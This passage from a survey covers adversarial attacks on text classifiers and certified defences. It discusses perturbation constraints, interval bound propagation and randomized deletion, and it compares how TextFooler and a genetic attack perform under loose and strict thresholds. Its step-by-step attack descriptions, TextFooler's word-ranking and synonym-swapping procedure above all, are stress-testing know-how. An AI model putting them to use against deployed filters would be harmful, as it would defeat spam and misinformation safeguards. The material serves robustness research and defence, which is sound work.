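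### Looking alike or meaning alike

Researchers kept attacking text models while these questions were open, but replaced the single idea of an imperceptible change with several others. Morris, who complains that the field "lacks consensus on even the meaning" of imperceptibility, divides attacks into two families.

Attacks that aim at *visual* imperceptibility change a few characters, which a fast reader may not notice. HotFlip, for example, uses the gradient of a character-level model to find the letter whose replacement most harms the model's prediction, and often needs only one replacement. Other attacks imitate typing errors by swapping or shuffling letters. These attacks usually limit the edit distance.

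Attacks that aim at *semantic* imperceptibility, where semantic means relating to meaning, replace words with synonyms and try to preserve what the text says. Their usual constraint is

S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where S is a similarity score, often the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors. The sign is the reverse of the one in the image definition because S measures closeness, so a higher ε is stricter. One attack, TextBugger, belongs to both families, since it chooses between misspelling a word and replacing it with a synonym.

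The term "semantic imperceptibility" is misleading. Anyone who compares "The drug is now safe" with "The medicine is now safe" sees the difference at once. The attacker hopes a reader would judge that the difference doesn't matter. In the visual family, the attacker wants people to be unable to distinguish the two texts, while in the semantic family, the attacker wants people to still give the correct label. For images, a small enough pixel bound was supposed to guarantee both.

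Raina and Gales (2023) say in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* that the emphasis has shifted over time from appearance to meaning. They describe recent attacks as applying two sets of constraints. The first restricts which edits an attacker may try, for instance by allowing only listed synonyms or by protecting common words such as "the" and "of". The second limits the distance between the finished text and the original, measured, for example, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors.

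Different attacks combine these constraints differently, so a text that is easy to attack with one method may be hard to attack with another. Raina and Gales call a text attackable if an altered version within a strict distance of the original changes the model's answer. They found little agreement between attack methods on which texts were most attackable or most robust, and they attribute this to inconsistent definitions of imperceptibility. Attackability therefore depends heavily on the attacker's definition of a small change, not just on the text and the model.

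Morris also compares text with other kinds of data. Researchers commonly use a fixed calculation to limit changes to images (the largest pixel change), audio (the distortion in decibels) and graphs (the number of altered connections). Text was the only field he knew of in which researchers used a second trained model to decide whether a change was acceptable. The second model can also be wrong, so an accepted text may reveal an error in it rather than in the classifier under attack.

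### Four constraints in place of one distance

Morris and colleagues proposed a framework that drops the search for a single distance. An attack has a goal, G, which is true or false: for instance, that the classifier F gives the altered text x′ a wrong label. It also has a list of constraints, C₁ to Cₙ, each of which is true or false for the pair of texts. The attack succeeds if

G(F, x′) and C₁(x, x′) and C₂(x, x′) and … and Cₙ(x, x′)

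are all true. The image definition is the special case with one constraint, ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" sorts the constraints for text into four categories. The altered text should preserve the meaning, be no less grammatical than the original, overlap with it in characters, and not make a reader suspect that someone has modified it. A table illustrates the categories with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", each meant to break one constraint, and gives each version's edit distance from the original.

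| Constraint broken | Altered line | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | 4 |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | 1 |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | 9 |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | 10 |

Morris and colleagues object to the last line because Shakespeare never used "gonna", a word first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect that someone altered the line later. The counts in the right-hand column show how hard it is to keep the categories separate. The garbled line is meant to be the one that differs from the original by too many characters, but the "gonna" line is one edit further away. A maximum edit distance of 8 would reject both lines but accept the one that turns summer into winter.

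Different kinds of attack are meant to satisfy different constraints. Attacks that misspell words are meant to preserve meaning, change few characters and avoid suspicion, but not to be grammatical. They preserve meaning only if readers mentally correct the misspellings, and they avoid suspicion only if there are few of them. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is now sfae" preserves the meaning, but changing it to "The drug is not safe" does not, even though the second change needs fewer character edits and introduces no misspelling.

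Attacks that swap synonyms are meant to satisfy all four constraints, although not all of them explicitly limit edit distance, and some limit the number of changed words instead. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences are meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion, but they drop the overlap constraint. Morris and colleagues say that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition. That is true, but a program that tries to paraphrase a sentence can fail and produce one with a different meaning. When Morris and colleagues tested two synonym attacks, they found frequent violations of these constraints.

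### Conflicts between the constraints

The usual ways of satisfying one constraint make another harder to satisfy. An attacker who wants very few character edits must usually misspell a word, which breaks the grammar constraint, or turn it into a different word, which may break the meaning constraint. An attacker who wants to preserve meaning and grammar can rewrite the sentence freely, but this reduces its overlap with the original. The "gonna" line preserves meaning and grammar but still looks wrong in a sonnet.

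The purpose of an attack determines which constraints matter. Morris and colleagues note that someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs it to be grammatical. That person also has a reason to reduce its overlap with the original, so the usual constraint of high overlap would work against the attack. People who download an illegal copy of a document know that someone may have altered it and do not mind as long as it says the same thing, so it does not matter if the text looks suspicious. When suspicion does matter, it depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. An attack that happens to correct a child's grammar may also make the homework more suspicious.

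In another framework from the same year, Xu and colleagues require the altered text to fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its label. They do not require it to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues have no criterion for the label, and instead rely on preserved meaning to keep it the same, though they acknowledge exceptions. When the task is dating English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" could satisfy Morris and colleagues' constraint on meaning, but it fails Xu and colleagues' criterion on the label.

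Neither framework has a rule for weighing one requirement against another. "The drug is now safe" could become "The drug is now sfae", which adds a spelling mistake, "The medicine is now safe", which shifts the meaning slightly, or "The drug is safe now", which moves a word. Deciding which change is smallest would require a way to weigh a spelling mistake against a slight shift in meaning, and that weighting would presumably differ between a text message and a prescription. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every constraint to hold, but each constraint still needs a threshold, and they accept that some situations call for fewer or looser constraints.

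This makes results hard to compare. With a single norm, every image allowed by a smaller ε is also allowed by a larger one, so an attack that succeeds under the strict bound also succeeds under the loose one. For text, suppose one researcher requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 and ignores grammar, while another requires at least 0.8 and allows no new grammatical errors. Each accepts texts that the other rejects. If the first reports an attack success rate of 60% and the second 40%, the difference could come from the attacks, the models or the constraints. Image researchers largely avoid this problem by using a few standard combinations of norm and ε.

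## Proofs: what can be guaranteed once the permitted edits are fixed

To prove that a text model is robust, researchers have to specify exactly which edits are permitted. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that the model correctly labels a particular text and every altered version in its perturbation set, which contains the texts that the permitted edits can produce. "Similar enough in meaning" is too vague to define this set, because there must be a rule for deciding whether any given string of characters belongs to it. Researchers have defined the set using balls around word vectors, lists of permitted substitutes and limits on edit distance.

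Certificates are useful because a model that withstands an attack may still fail on other permitted edits. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a sentiment classifier to withstand the HotFlip attack, with up to three typing errors per sentence. When they attacked it with HotFlip again, it classified 74.9% of the test sentences correctly. But when they tested the classifier on every permitted version of each sentence, as many as 1,436,026 for a single sentence, it classified all versions correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences.

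Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit, because a proof method can fail on a text where the model is robust.

### Balls around word vectors

The most direct way to reuse the image definition is to apply it after the model has turned words into vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with a network that reads a text word by word. If s is the list of all the word vectors in a text, laid end to end, the perturbation set contains every s′ with

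‖s′ − s‖₂ ≤ ε.

To find a harmful point in this ball, they compute the gradient g of the log probability of the correct label and move the full distance ε against it:

s′ = s − ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Miyato and colleagues' method is the fast gradient sign method applied to word vectors, with the L2 norm in place of L-infinity. The mathematics carries over, but a vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and nearly all the points between them do not correspond to any word. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an attacker presumably cannot reach the model's internal vectors. They do not offer the method as a defence.

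They used it to improve accuracy on unaltered text. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, training on these perturbations reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews reduced it to 5.91%. Training on random perturbations of the labelled reviews gave an error rate of 7.20%.

The radius ε also has no fixed meaning in terms of words, because the model learns its word vectors during training. "Bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good" without adversarial training, but the 19th with it. A ball of radius ε around "good" can therefore contain different words at different stages of training.

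Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the ball with a shape built from real words. They start with a list of synonyms for each word, including the word itself, and allow any weighted average of the synonyms' vectors:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T·v_T, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The result is the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest convex shape that contains every listed synonym. For three words, it is a triangle with a word at each corner. The hull is still continuous, so an attacker can search it with gradients. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it either misses the more distant synonyms or includes a lot of unrelated space.

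Most points in the hull are still not words, so Dong and colleagues added a penalty that is lowest when a single word has all the weight, which pushes the search towards the corners. Under one synonym-swapping attack on IMDB reviews, the penalty raised the accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads text through short sliding windows, from 61.6% to 75.7%.

Dong and colleagues also compared the shapes by training models on each and attacking them with real synonym swaps. For a network that reads the reviews word by word, accuracy under attack was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% with the ball, 64.7% with a box around the synonyms and 79.0% with the hull. For a convolutional network, the hull's advantage over the box was much smaller, at 78.2% against 75.0%. The box models also differed in their training method, which was designed to produce certificates. The hull results come from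 attacks alone, so they are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. Dong and colleagues took their synonym lists from earlier work and left how to build such lists to future research.

### Lists of permitted substitutes

A list of substitutes can also serve as the perturbation set directly. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give the word at each position i of a text x a list S(x, i), which includes the original word. The perturbation set is then

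B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }.

Every member of this set is a real sequence of words. Each word has at most eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. A language model then removes substitutes that would make the text much less probable.

The lists came from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but the attack's rules were too loose for a proof. It swapped one word at a time and recalculated the permitted substitutes after each swap, so one change could allow or forbid another. It could also replace the same word repeatedly, which let the meaning drift. Jia and colleagues kept the lists fixed, based on the original text, and allowed each word to be replaced only once.

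Even short lists produce enormous sets. If each word in a 20-word text has eight substitutes, there are nine options at every position, and the number of versions is

9²⁰ = 12,157,665,459,056,928,801,

or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million versions per second would need about 385,000 years. The IMDB reviews have a median of 10³¹ versions, and the largest set has 10²⁷¹.

### Interval bound propagation

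Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation to avoid checking the versions one by one. The method tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take, whichever substitutes the attacker picks.

Take the two-word review "great film", where "great" may become "superb" or "fine", and "film" may become "movie". Suppose the word vectors have only two numbers:

- great (3, 1), superb (4, 2), fine (2, 1)
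- film (0, 1), movie (1, 0)

The model in this example adds the two word vectors together, doubles the first total and subtracts the second. It calls the review positive if the result is above 0. The proof then has four steps:

1. Find the range of each number at each position. For the first word, the first number lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 2. For the second word, both lie between 0 and 1. The ranges for a word form a box around its permitted vectors.
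2. Add the ranges. The first total lies between 2 and 5, and the second between 1 and 3.
3. Find the lowest possible score by combining the lowest first total with the highest second total: 2 × 2 − 3 = 1.
4. Compare that score with the threshold. It is above 0, so the model calls all six versions positive.

The amount of computation grows with the number of words and substitutes rather than the number of combinations. For a 20-word text with eight substitutes per word, step 1 processes 180 word vectors, and all later steps work with ranges.

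This method makes the ranges wider than necessary. The lowest actual score among the six versions is 2, for "fine film". The bound of 1 is lower because it combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "superb", and no permitted word has that vector. If a positive label required a score above 1.5, the proof would fail even though all six versions would pass. A real network repeats steps 2 and 3 at every layer, so the extra width can build up.

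For this reason Jia and colleagues also change the training. They minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss over all permitted versions, which teaches the network to keep its ranges narrow. The effect on a convolutional network for IMDB was large:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
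| Minimising the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy of the last model on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range for sets of this size. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network. On entailment, where the attacker could change only the hypothesis, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues studied a related set in which the attacker may replace up to δ symbols, either characters or words. A box fits this set badly because it gives every position its full range at once, and so includes sentences in which every symbol has changed. They take all the versions with exactly one replacement and move each δ times as far from the original in vector space. When δ is 3, a version with three replacements is the average of three of these stretched points, so the convex hull of the points and the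 original covers every version with up to three replacements. They pass the points through the first layer and use ranges from there on. For single sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, this meant at most 206 points instead of 1,436,026 sentences.

A classifier trained this way correctly labeled every permitted version for 73.1% of the test sentences, compared with 25.8% for the model trained against HotFlip. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, while ordinary training reached 79.8%. The 73.1% figure comes from checking every version, so it does not depend on how tight the ranges were.

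All these networks are shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT, a widely used language model with many layers. Using a different method, it reports certified accuracies against word substitution of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

### Doubtful members of the lists

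Jia and colleagues chose their lists so that the altered text would probably be grammatical and keep its label. They cite human judgements of adversarial examples from Alzantot and colleagues' attack. These judgements support the lists in general, but not every combination of substitutions. One of their examples replaces "The creature looked very cheesy" with "The creature seemed supremely dorky". The new sentence is still unfavourable, but "supremely" is much stronger than "very".

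The lists also show how quickly a chain of similar words can link words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues considered a simpler defence, in which the model treats a word, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on as the same word. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this put 19,122 into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Allowing each word only one replacement prevents such chains but does not guarantee that every replacement preserves meaning.

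Huang, Stanforth and colleagues took their word lists from a database of paraphrases and allowed each character to change into one neighbouring character on an American keyboard. Their exhaustive search found a model that changed its answer when "fails loudly in execution" became "fails aloud in execution", and another that did so when "choose your reaction" became "choose tour reaction". Both models erred, because the correct sentiment is the same in each pair. But "aloud" is not a synonym of "loudly" in that sentence, and "tour" is a different word, not a visible misspelling.

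### Limits on the number of word edits

Both kinds of list keep the number of words or characters fixed. Interval bounds depend on this, because they compare the original and the altered text position by position. If an attacker adds a letter to the start of "film" to make "afilm", every original letter shifts one place and no position matches.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, allow insertions, deletions and substitutions of whole words. They want a model f such that

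f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r,

where d is the edit distance counted in words and r is the certified radius. They get it by deleting words at random. The program makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, and lets a language model classify what is left. The label with the most votes wins.

The method works because most copies no longer contain the attacker's edits. With p = 0.9, a changed word disappears from 90% of the copies, and r changed words all disappear from a share of 0.9 to the power r. The remaining copies can alter the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ and the runner-up's by the same amount. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

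2 · (1 − pʳ) ≤ the winner's share − the runner-up's share.

If the winner has 95% of the votes and the runner-up 3%, the lead is 92 percentage points. Five edits can reduce it by at most 82 points and six by up to 94, so the certified radius is 5. Since the program estimates the shares from a sample of 4,000 copies, the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without and with the method | Median certified radius |
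|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | News topic | 38 | 80% | 94.8%, 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 231 | 90% | 93.5%, 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0%, 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2%, 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | Unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.2%, 92.1% | 8 |

The deletion rate limits the certified radius. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so at a rate of 90% no text can have a certified radius above 6. At least half the texts in the spam collection and in LUN reached that maximum. A higher rate raises the maximum but leaves the classifier fewer words. At 90%, it receives about 23 words of an average film review, which probably explains part of the loss of accuracy on IMDB.

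Whether the set of permitted edits is sensible also depends on the task. Changing eight words in a 385-word article seldom turns a satirical story into a reliable one, but changing two words can easily reverse the verdict of a film review. Huang, Marchant and colleagues concede this, noting that sentiment may depend on one adjective while fake news detection relies on features of the whole text.

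### Limits on the number of character edits

For edits to single characters, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give a certificate without random sampling. Let g(x) be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for another label. They calculate a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

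holds for all pairs of texts, where d is the edit distance in characters. One edit can then change the lead by at most G. If the lead over every other label is at least 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can change the answer.

To calculate G, they work out how much each layer can magnify a difference and multiply the results. Edit distance applies only to characters, so inside the network they extend it to sequences of vectors. Deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing it adds the distance between the old and new vectors. During training they divide each layer by its own constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A certificate then takes one run of the model, about a hundredth of a second on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds per text for checking every one-character edit.

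On AG-News, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two, in a model that classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. The exhaustive check showed that the model was robust to any single edit on 62.07% of the texts, so the proof missed more than a third of the robust cases. For sentiment in single sentences, certified accuracy was much lower, at 18.69% for one edit and 1.83% for two. The constraint also reduces accuracy on unaltered text. In one comparison on those sentences, a network without the constraint scored 87.2% and one with it scored 66.6%, while always giving the same answer scored about 56%.

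These networks have a single convolutional layer. The method doesn't cover transformers, the design behind current language models, because their constant G has no upper limit. Tokens are another obstacle, because changing one letter can split a word into different tokens.

Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher think this is reasonable, since changing one character probably alters the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one. But the set of permitted edits is defined without regard to meaning, and even at a distance of 1 it includes changing "now" to "not".

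### A rule against new words

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, add a rule to deal with such cases. They train the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places captions and images in one vector space so that a caption lies close to the pictures it fits. Training seeks an encoder f that gives an altered caption x′ nearly the same vector as the original encoder f₀ gives the unaltered caption x:

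minimise the maximum of ‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖² over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ 1 that contain no new English word.

The last condition comes from earlier work on image generators, where changing one character sometimes turned one word into another, so the generator drew a different object. Under the rule, an attacker may change "a photo of a cat" to "a photo of a cxt" but not to "a photo of a car".

In the experiments, training on unrestricted edits reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, whereas training under the rule reduced it much less. This is expected if some of the unrestricted edits change what the caption describes, because the encoder then learns to give similar vectors to captions for different things.

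The rule only approximates meaning. It forbids changing "film" to "films", which is usually harmless, but because it applies only to words, it does not stop "5 mg" from becoming "50 mg". The results also measure accuracy under attack and are not certificates. On AG-News, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%, in a test where the attacker did not have to follow the rule.

### The label comes from outside the proof

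A certificate covers every text in its perturbation set, but it doesn't show that the set contains the right texts. The formal statement by Jia and colleagues gives every altered text the original's label, y. If a permitted replacement reverses a review's verdict, a certificate for that review proves that the model will misclassify the altered version, as happened with the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. A larger certified radius is therefore not always an improvement. For example, a sentiment model with a certified radius of two words must still classify a positive review as positive after an attacker replaces its only two words of praise with insults.

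People can check a set only by sampling. If readers examined 300 random versions of a review and found that all kept the original label, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the versions change it. For a review with 10³¹ versions, about 10²⁹ could still have the wrong label, and an attacker does not choose at random.

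## Attack experiments: how the similarity threshold decides the result

An attacker searches for a text that meets the similarity constraints and changes the model's answer. If the constraints allow some texts that reverse a review's verdict, the search is likely to end on one of them, because a good classifier changes its answer when the verdict changes. The attacker then counts a correct answer as a model error. Loose constraints can therefore raise the attack success rate without exposing new mistakes, and experiments with synonym swaps show how large this effect can be.

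### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the synonym attack that later researchers have examined most closely. The attacker can send texts to the model and read its confidence in each label, but can't see its parameters. The program works through a text in four steps:

1. *Rank the words by influence.* The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Suppose a model gives "The plot is riveting and the cast is superb" a positive score of 0.98. If the score is 0.90 without "riveting" and 0.60 without "superb", their influence is 0.08 and 0.38, so "superb" comes first. The program leaves common words such as "the" and "when" alone.
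2. *Propose neighbours.* It takes up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the chosen word. The vectors are counter-fitted, meaning adjusted to keep antonyms apart.
3. *Filter them.* It keeps only neighbours with the same part of speech. It then puts each one into the sentence and rejects it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used sentence encoder, gives the result too low a similarity score.
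4. *Swap.* If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, the program picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it inserts the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues don't make clear which sentence they compare each candidate sentence with. In the text it is the original, but in the pseudocode it is the current version, which already contains the earlier swaps. Only comparison with the original guards against gradual drift in meaning.

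The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On entailment, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The sentence-similarity filter prevented few attacks from succeeding. When Jin and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell further, but only to 6.2% on the film reviews and 3.6% on entailment. The filter improved some substitutes, however. For "place" in "a south of the border melrose place", the attack chose "spot" with the filter and "mise" without it.

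Jin and colleagues also asked two people to judge each of 100 altered texts per task. People gave the original and the altered text the same label for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the entailment examples. Among the failures, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In an entailment example, replacing "kid" with "girl" made the hypothesis more specific than the premise, so it no longer followed.

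### A genetic search with different constraints

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had already used a genetic algorithm to attack sentiment and entailment models with synonyms. Their program starts with 60 altered versions of a text. To make each one, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds the eight nearest words in a counter-fitted vector space. It keeps the four that a language model rates most probable in that position, and inserts the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

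If no version fools the classifier, the program breeds a new generation. It chooses pairs of parents, favoring those with higher scores for the wrong label. It builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other, then makes another swap. It stops after 20 generations, or when it would have to change more than 20% of the words in a film review or 25% in an entailment hypothesis. It does not use a sentence encoder. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and 70% of entailment examples. In one success, "A runner wants to head for the finish line" became "A racer wants to head for the finish line", and the model switched from entailment to contradiction.

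Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 for "very similar" to 4 for "very different". Alzantot and colleagues call the average difference of 2.23 small, although it is much closer to the middle of the scale, 2.5, than to "very similar".

Even the word threshold of this attack is hard to pin down. Alzantot and colleagues allow neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1,

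distance² = 2 − 2 · cosine similarity,

so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. The version of the attack in *TextAttack* (2020), the paper on the open-source library, applies the same 0.5 to a squared distance, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.75. It also forbids changing the same word twice. The published figures for TextFooler differ too: Jin and colleagues give its word threshold as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

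### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

Both teams had asked people how similar the altered texts were to the originals. Morris and colleagues thought this question too lenient, because people tend to call two sentences similar if most of the words match. They showed crowd workers the two texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the statement "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset.

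Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average rating of 4, which means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler did better because of its sentence encoder. The ratings for any single text are uncertain, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer.

A film review can lose part of its meaning and still recommend the film, so these scores are consistent with the earlier finding that readers usually kept the original label. A low rating for meaning shows that an attack violated its own constraint, but it does not by itself show that the classifier's new answer was right.

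LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" followed by a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"). Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of this error rose from 20 to 294.

Morris and colleagues measured suspicion, meaning how easily people can spot altered text, by mixing real film reviews with versions altered by TextFooler and asking workers which ones a computer had changed. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and took the rest for genuine, and they wrongly flagged 18.6% of the real ones.

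### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to choose stricter thresholds. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity, and set the minimum similarity at 0.9. For whole texts, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Readers agreed on average that the examples generated at 0.98 preserved the meaning, so Morris and colleagues chose that value.

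The 0.98 threshold applies to a new encoder, a version of BERT trained to score similarity, so it can't be compared directly with thresholds for the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues also rejected any swap that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool. They left TextFooler's search unchanged and called the result TFAdjusted. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
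|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI entailment | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The same classifier thus looks almost defenceless or fairly robust, depending on the constraints on the attack. Workers' accuracy at spotting the altered texts also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8% with the new texts. Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the swaps must preserve meaning and grammar.

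The lower rates do not measure genuine errors exactly. With an average of 4.06, some individual texts could still have changed the meaning. The stricter thresholds probably also exclude some harmless swaps, since TextFooler's IMDB texts averaged 3.41, between "not sure" and "agree", and some of them must have scored higher. An attack may also fail only because the program had too few substitutes to choose from. For example, it could not rephrase a whole clause, even if the new wording kept the meaning.

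The threshold also affects defenders who add altered texts, with their original labels, to their training data. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made the model clearly more robust. Jin and colleagues had found that training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky run.

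### Constraints against search methods

To find out which constraint mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time and measured TFAdjusted's success rate again.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
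| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The threshold on individual words accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeds slightly more often than the original TextFooler did, even though every altered review still has to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98.

The constraints also explain a misleading comparison between the two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, by 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB and by 95.8% to 70.0% on entailment. But the attacks differed in both their search methods and their constraints. Morris and colleagues combined each search method with each set of constraints and ran all four combinations against BERT on MR:

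| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search did better than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser constraints. Changing the search method moved the success rate by less than 4 percentage points, whereas changing the constraints moved it by more than 80.

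### Which model made the mistake

Morris calls the result of an attack a second-order adversarial example when the attack succeeds because the sentence encoder errs. The encoder gives a high similarity score to a text with a different meaning, which exposes a flaw in the attack's similarity constraint, whatever the classifier outputs. In a first-order example, the encoder correctly scores the two texts as having the same meaning, and the classifier errs.

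Morris gives an example with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side". The hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" follows from it, and the entailment model labels it correctly. The altered hypothesis is "Two women are standing down", which the model labels a contradiction with 99.9% confidence. The new label is also correct, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93. According to Morris, TextFooler requires a similarity of only 0.5 from this encoder, and another attack, TextBugger, requires 0.8. The altered hypothesis passes both thresholds, so either attack would count the model's correct answer as an error.

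Morris tested how often encoders make this mistake by attacking them. His program replaced at least three words in a text with antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and tried to keep the similarity score above the threshold. A language model rejected words that were too improbable in context. For comparison, a second program attacked classifiers with WordNet synonyms under the same similarity threshold. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded over twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial examples in earlier work may be genuine classifier errors.

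The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. It uses success rates from two different attacks, and nobody checked which of the synonym attack's outputs preserved the meaning. The antonym attack also had the harder task, since it had to change at least three words while the synonym attack could stop after one. And swapping several antonyms doesn't always reverse a sentence's meaning. In one of Morris's examples, a film that "may please those who love" loud pop songs becomes one that "may displease those who hate" them, and both claims could be true of the same film.

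Morris tested the encoder more directly on entailment hypotheses. He replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in each hypothesis with synonyms or antonyms, and calculated how well the similarity score separated the synonym versions from the antonym versions. His measure was the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen synonym version scores higher than a randomly chosen antonym version, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored 0.635, and BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors, scored 0.710. Yet BERTScore did worse than the encoder as a constraint in all nine of his attack experiments, so a good result on a fixed set of sentence pairs does not guarantee that a measure will hold up when an attack searches for its weaknesses.

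### Why one swap barely moves a long text's score

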